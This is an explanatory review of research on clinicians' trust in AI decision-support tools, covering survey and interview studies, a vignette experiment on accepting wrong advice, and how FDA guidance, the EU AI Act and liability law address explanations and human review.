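*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, in early 2025. About two-thirds worked in intensive care and most of the others in emergency departments. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, and the same share agreed that over-reliance puts patients at risk. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

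At least 33 of the 57 must have agreed with both of the first two statements. The statements are compatible, because an explanation can raise trust without helping anyone spot errors.

Trust also depended on the patient. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI's recommendations. This fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% for a critically ill patient and for an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The question included no information about the AI's accuracy, so it is unclear whether clinicians expected it to make more mistakes with sicker patients or thought the mistakes would matter more.

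The researchers recruited through staff email lists, posters, department meetings and word of mouth, so they don't know how many people saw the invitation and can't calculate a response rate. The fall in trust is more reliable than the percentages because the same people answered about every type of patient. At least 18 respondents who would trust AI with a stable patient would not trust it with a critically ill one.

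Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals introduce AI with lower-risk patients first, where trust is highest. But in their own interviews, five clinicians who discussed a patient with septic shock were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it for harder choices, such as which vasopressor to use. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found a similar preference. Clinicians may trust AI most with stable patients but also have the least use for it there if the decisions are easy.

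The researchers also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the evidence, and two wanted a short message with the link. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, although everyone in the survey had called transparency important. Some were tired of the term "AI", and one nurse said that seeing it on everything could make her distrust the advice. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, and several of the researchers are running a trial of the system the alerts came from, so these preferences are only a starting point for design.

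### Explanations for disagreements in HIV care

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Wu, Vera and colleagues interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of software that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. It showed three patients, with a LIME chart of the factors behind the risk (LIME is a method related to SHAP). The model was not running, and the researchers had set the risk levels by hand.

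Wu and colleagues report that participants mostly wanted an explanation when the model disagreed with them, but they quote only one who said so directly. This clinician would open the explanation if the software rated a patient as high risk and she thought the risk was moderate, but probably not if she and the software agreed.

Reading the explanation only when the model disagrees is a sensible use of a clinician's limited time, since the model's advice can change her decision only in those cases. But she must form her own view first, or she has nothing to compare with the model's. She will also skip the explanation when she and the model are making the same mistake.

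Several participants wanted to know how much each factor contributed to a patient's risk so that they could act on those factors. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk, partly due to homelessness, and said that a social worker might then find the patient housing. Another would address the largest contributor first. However, as with SHAP, the largest contributor is not necessarily the one most worth treating.

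### A mental health model in Denmark

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic. The model uses patients' questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments suits them: treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It combines the answers into a score for each questionnaire, a format the psychologists already use. It then makes 100 slightly different predictions and plots their spread. A wide spread means the prediction is uncertain.

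The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they could read the plots. The explanations also helped with one invented patient, whose low scores on every questionnaire made the case hard to judge. The explanation pointed to a single answer in which the patient reported a phobia, and several psychologists were surprised they had overlooked it. They could confirm this reason on the form.

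Much of the psychologists' trust, however, came from agreeing with the model. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then added that both of them might be wrong. The researchers had not told participants how accurate the model was. Its balanced accuracy on test data was 79%, so it would make a fair number of mistakes in practice, but the psychologists had little chance to find them with only four invented patients.

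### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians in these studies wanted reasons in the terms they already use. The HIV staff looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, and the psychologists looked for familiar questionnaire scores. Clinicians differed in how much detail they wanted. One HIV clinician had no interest in how the model weighted each factor, while others wanted to know exactly how much each one contributed.

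Clinicians also want evidence that the model works. In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 physicians, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy and would keep monitoring it. The Danish psychologists said their future use of the model would depend on such evidence. One HIV clinician wanted to use the software alongside her normal practice before relying on it. This would show her how it performs on her own patients, which a published trial can't do.

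Many of the limits that clinicians want to know about concern the data. An emergency physician in Atlanta complained that recorded vital signs contain a lot of rubbish. The HIV staff asked when someone had last updated a note about drug use. All five psychologists saw it as a serious limitation that the model couldn't read what patients had written in their own words, because that text sometimes shows that the clinic can't help the patient. Kelly and colleagues also report that participants thought the software should notify them when its uncertainty made a prediction unsafe to trust, which is close to a request for deferral.

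### Liability and decisions without a clinician

Doctors also want to be able to defend their decisions. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption. Clear rules on liability had the best average rank, and 31% of physicians ranked them first. None of the seven actions concerned explanations, so we can't tell from the ranking whether liability rules or explanations matter more to doctors.

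*Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports a survey of 498 doctors in Germany, conducted in or before 2023. Slightly more doctors were concerned about liability for errors (82.5%) than about a lack of transparency (75.7%). When asked who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 63% named the physician, 57% the manufacturer and 37% the hospital. They could name more than one.

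A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Doctors in that study also worried about the legal risk of overriding the AI. If software flags a patient as suicidal and the psychiatrist disagrees after talking to him, the record will show that she dismissed a warning. A useful record would therefore include her reasons as well as the model's output. The HIV staff felt they couldn't justify acting on a prediction without seeing how the software had reached it. But an explanation that misdescribes the model would be a poor defence, even if it had seemed convincing at the time.

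Few clinicians in these studies want AI to decide alone. Only 5.8% of the German doctors saw it as a sole decision maker. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that radiologists there could imagine AI reading mammograms under human supervision, and that radiologists in earlier studies were wary of giving it more autonomy. Most of the relevant studies in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* also found that participants wanted doctors to make the final decision.

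The Danish psychologists would let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but they would not let it reject anyone. A patient wrongly sent to an interview loses an hour and meets a psychologist who can correct the mistake, whereas a patient wrongly rejected may get no treatment. ChestLink and DERM automate the opposite decision: they can end a case when they find nothing suspicious. The five psychologists can't speak for radiologists or dermatologists, but their reasoning would apply to those systems too.

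### Trust and acceptance measured in the same people

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) ran a pilot study that measured both stated trust and behaviour. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel and did not verify their licences. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had made these right in 10 cases and wrong in 11.

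For each case, the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. She also rated, from 1 to 7, how much she trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely she was to act on it. The average of these ratings was her trust score. She then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost 10 points.

After statistical adjustment, trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). Participants seem to have had some sense of which advice was bad, but the wrong recommendations always came with the same cases, which may have differed from the others in other ways. The table shows what participants did.

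| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 568 | 374 |
| Rejected | 86 | 350 |
| No answer recorded | 26 | 24 |
| Total | 680 | 748 |

Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of their decisions were correct, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. The missing answers all came from the half of the participants who had 45 seconds per case. Choudhury and colleagues count these as rejections, which raises the rejection rate for right advice from 13% to 16%.

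The fifth case contained the first wrong recommendation after four right ones. In one group, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6, but 16 of the 34 participants accepted the advice.

The average trust scores can't show whether people accepted advice they distrusted. Suppose the 16 who accepted gave an average trust score of 5.6 and the 18 who rejected gave 1.8. The group's average would still be about 3.6, and everyone would have acted on their own rating. The 16 would have failed to recognise the error rather than ignored their doubts. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how each person's trust related to their decisions. They could do this with their existing data by comparing trust in the wrong recommendations that people accepted with trust in those they rejected.

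The study also didn't ask participants for their own diagnosis first. Some of those who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, especially since nurses don't usually make these diagnoses alone.

Participants' trust in individual recommendations was related to their intention to use AI, but not clearly to their general trust in AI, which they rated at the start. The analysis included both measures together, and they probably overlap, so general trust might show a clearer relationship if analyzed alone. Even so, surveys that ask only how much clinicians trust AI in general may not show how much they trust individual recommendations.

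### Why stated trust can differ from reliance

Part of the difference arises because surveys ask about imagined situations. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of earlier research, finds that most physicians would follow their own or a colleague's judgement if it conflicted with an AI's recommendation. Yet in the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The surveyed physicians may have answered honestly about what they would do if they noticed a conflict, but a doctor who reads the advice before forming her own view may never notice one.

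Clinicians' preferences can mislead in the same way. Ten of the 11 clinicians in Atlanta preferred an alert that changed an order only if they accepted the change over one that made the change unless they cancelled it. Darla and colleagues point out that clinicians may follow optional alerts less often, which they call a "preference-effectiveness paradox". Similarly, clinicians in Nairobi often did not use the early version of AI Consult when they had to request it.

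People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. In the German survey, 95% of respondents were interested in AI in medicine, and 61% were radiologists. Suppose a hospital has 500 clinicians, half of whom trust AI. If 15% of those who trust it answer a survey and 5% of the others do, about 75% of the answers will express trust. A confidence interval won't reveal this bias because it accounts only for chance. The survey could instead understate trust if the clinicians with the strongest objections were the most eager to reply.

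Finally, many respondents have seen few errors by diagnostic models. Only 22 of the 57 clinicians in Atlanta had used AI in their clinical work, and two-thirds of the German doctors had never used it professionally. AI is now common among US physicians, but more of them use it to summarise research and standards of care (39% in the American Medical Association's survey) than to assist with diagnosis (17%). Doctors who trust AI because it summarises well have little evidence about whether it can read an X-ray.

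Experience corrects excessive trust only if clinicians find out when the model was wrong. Clinicians in the pilot study found out within seconds, but their average trust still declined over the 21 cases in only one of the two groups. In a hospital, a radiologist who trusted the software may never hear about a cancer it missed.

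## What regulators require of explanations and human review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates medical software may depend on whether clinicians can check the reasons behind its recommendations. EU law covers such software whether or not they can, and lists what its users must be able to understand and do. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how clinicians behave.

### The US test of independent review

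In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The exemption, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, covers software that analyses medical information and gives recommendations to a health professional. The maker must also intend the software to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient. Software that analyses medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing, doesn't qualify.

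Exempt software can go on sale without the FDA reviewing its accuracy. The agency can bring it back under the device rules, but only after it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.

The test is whether the maker intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The maker doesn't have to show that clinicians actually do this, or that they catch errors when they do. The exemption therefore assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a wrong recommendation will look at it and notice the error.

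FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the statutory test. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the statute in other ways. It recommends that makers state the software's purpose, users and patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data.

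Most of this information describes the software in general, not why it gave a particular answer. The FDA does want clinicians to see how the logic applied to the patient, but it doesn't name SHAP or any other method. Makers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the guidance includes no recommendation to test whether an explanation matches what the model computed.

The FDA also considers how much time clinicians have. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, so software that detects sepsis and alerts staff counts as a device. This assumes that clinicians with enough time would review it.

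### One example on each side of the line

The guidance illustrates the distinction with two examples. One program uses practice guidelines to list treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The other suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written report rather than the image.

| What the clinician can see | Kidney software: exempt | Mammogram follow-up software: device |
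|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Stated, not urgent | Stated, not urgent |
| Inputs | Identified, with requirements for data quality | Not adequately disclosed |
| Development and testing | Described, with the guidelines named | 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details of the patients or of how separate the test data were |
| This patient | How she matches the guidelines, and what is missing | Nothing about which variables mattered most |

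Suppose the kidney software lists home dialysis as an option. The doctor can open the guideline, compare its criteria with the patient's record and see that a recent blood test is missing. If the mammogram software recommends no extra scan, the doctor can't tell whether the recommendation takes into account that the patient's mother had breast cancer.

The mammogram software fails only the test of independent review, so its maker could make it exempt by disclosing more, without changing the model. The description of the training data is also useful only if a busy clinician compares her patient with the people in the data.

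### What the FDA changed in 2026

Critics in Congress and industry argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued its revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA made a minor correction in the version of 29 January.

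The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option to count as "non-device" software, and that the new guidance allows a single recommendation. Under the FDA's narrower wording, a specific directive still fails the statutory test, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency could reverse that policy without a change in the law.

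The maker decides in advance when only one option is appropriate, so the policy relies on a clinician who sees a single option to think of alternatives when the patient is unusual.

Under the revision, software may also calculate a patient's risk score for a future heart attack or similar event from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

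The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the criterion on independent review. It warns that clinicians may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, and that urgency makes this worse. Cooley objects that the agency supports the point with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. This criticism of the citation is fair, but the trial by Jabbour and colleagues and other recent experiments have found that wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy. These studies did not test whether urgency increases the effect.

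### Why image analysis stays outside the exemption

Software that analyzes images can't be exempt from regulation as a device, however well a heat map explains its result. The statute excludes image analysis from the exemption whether or not clinicians can independently review the basis for the result. FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years.

The agency interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, microscope slides, photographs of skin, and pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A program that measures the texture of a skin lesion to assess whether it is malignant is therefore a device. However, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary and diagnosis may fall outside the device rules, because a person has already interpreted the image.

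The exemption also covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software that decides a case without a health professional, as Doctronic's would in the later phases of Utah's pilot, doesn't qualify, and a state waiver doesn't change federal law.

### The EU's duties on information and oversight

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that companies had questioned whether the Act applied in addition to existing device law, and that a political agreement in May 2026 settled that it does.

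*Article 13* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and where appropriate its performance in particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require an explanation with every prediction. Blackman and Veerapen found a similar dispute in the literature over whether the law creates a right to explanation or only recommends explanations as good practice.

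The duty assumes that information given to a hospital reaches the clinician and that she remembers it when it matters. For example, if the instructions warn that the software often misses small tumours, she needs to recall this while reading an image the software has rated normal.

*Article 14* requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

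Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because clinicians can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. The article relies on this awareness to help them resist the bias, and on clinicians to use their power to override the system when they should. It sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it mostly does not apply to medical devices. It covers systems on a separate list in the Act, Annex III, which includes software for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public health services. A woman whose radiologist uses AI to help read her mammogram has no right to an explanation under this article.

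Where the right applies, the hospital must explain the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works. The duty assumes that the clinician knows how much the software influenced her and can report it accurately.

EU data protection law separately protects people from decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect them. This protection might apply to an X-ray report that no clinician has seen, but it isn't clear whether a report of "normal" counts as such a decision.

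### When the EU duties apply

All of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards meant to help makers comply were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

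FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the new date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists Article 14 and the design duty in Article 13 among the postponed requirements. Until then, makers must still follow the EU's existing device law, which has requirements for clinical evidence, instructions and monitoring.

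The duties could also become lighter before they apply. The European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that machinery, unlike medical devices, received a full exemption from direct application of the Act.

### Software that reports some cases alone

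When no clinician sees a case, regulators have to rely on the device and the arrangements around it for safety. The clearest US example is the federal rule for retinal diagnostic software, which the FDA created when it authorised IDx-DR.

The rule ties the device to a defined *intended use*. The label must warn clinics not to use the software to screen for other diseases, because a patient without diabetic retinopathy may still have glaucoma. For software that reports chest X-rays as normal, the equivalent would be a list of the findings it must first rule out.

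For *performance*, the maker must report sensitivity, specificity, and how often positive and negative results are right under the expected conditions of use. It must also measure how results vary between operators and cameras. How often negative results are right matters most for patients whom nobody else will check. To rule out a rate of missed disease above 1 in 1,000 cleared patients, a maker would need about 3,700 cleared patients with no missed disease.

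US law, as published on govinfo, lets the FDA order *monitoring* of a moderate- or high-risk device after sale if its failure would probably cause serious harm. The maker has up to 15 months to start, and the FDA can normally require up to 36 months of monitoring. For breast screening, this could combine reports of missed cancers from many sites, but because of the delay it would not protect the first patients affected by a fault.

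The *fallback* is what happens when the software can't give a reliable answer. The retinal rule requires measures for handling component failures and incorrect reports, as well as training for the people who take the photographs. In the EU, Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop the system, but it doesn't require a person to check each medical result. Overseeing a product such as ChestLink could therefore mean monitoring its overall performance, as Vara describes doing for its certified software. These safeguards depend on staff noticing a decline in performance, and on clinicians still having the time and skill to take the work back.

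### Who may be liable for a mistake

Some liability law is settled. US courts generally judge whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have, and that test still applies when the doctor has AI advice. European countries apply their own rules to medical negligence.

A maker's exposure to state claims depends partly on how its product reached the market. Federal law stops states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for a device. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this law blocks most state claims about the safety of devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the law generally doesn't block claims about devices cleared because they resemble an older product, the route that most AI devices take. Exempt decision-support software is not a device, so its maker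 avoids FDA review but can't use this defence.

The EU's new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

How courts will apply these rules to AI advice is much less certain. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small tumour.

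A radiologist who agrees with software that rates an image normal may be liable if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. The hospital that employs her may also be liable, and so may the software's maker if the software was defective or the instructions did not clearly disclose a known weakness. The software's explanation could count against her if, for example, the heat map was visibly wrong. Some commentators argue that a doctor can't act diligently on advice she can't explain. Blackman and Veerapen dispute this by comparing AI with clinical practice guidelines, but their argument is not a legal rule.

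If the software marks a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the warning, a claim against the maker would be weak because the software was right. The record of the warning could help the patient's case against the radiologist, but the law doesn't oblige doctors to follow software. A court would have to decide whether the radiologist's reasons for dismissing the warning were sound. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected many of the safety net's alerts, and this question could arise for any rejected alert that turns out to have marked a cancer.

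In both situations, negligence law assumes that the radiologist could have made a better decision by taking ordinary care. It also assumes that the threat of a claim makes doctors more careful, rather than more likely to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

If the software clears the X-ray and no radiologist opens it, there is no individual judgement to assess and no radiologist for the patient to question about what went wrong. The patient would probably have to argue that the software was defective, or that the hospital was careless in choosing it, setting its threshold or checking its results. A doctor who supervised the system might also face a claim. There is little settled law on such cases. In the EU, the courts' power to presume a defect could matter most in these cases.
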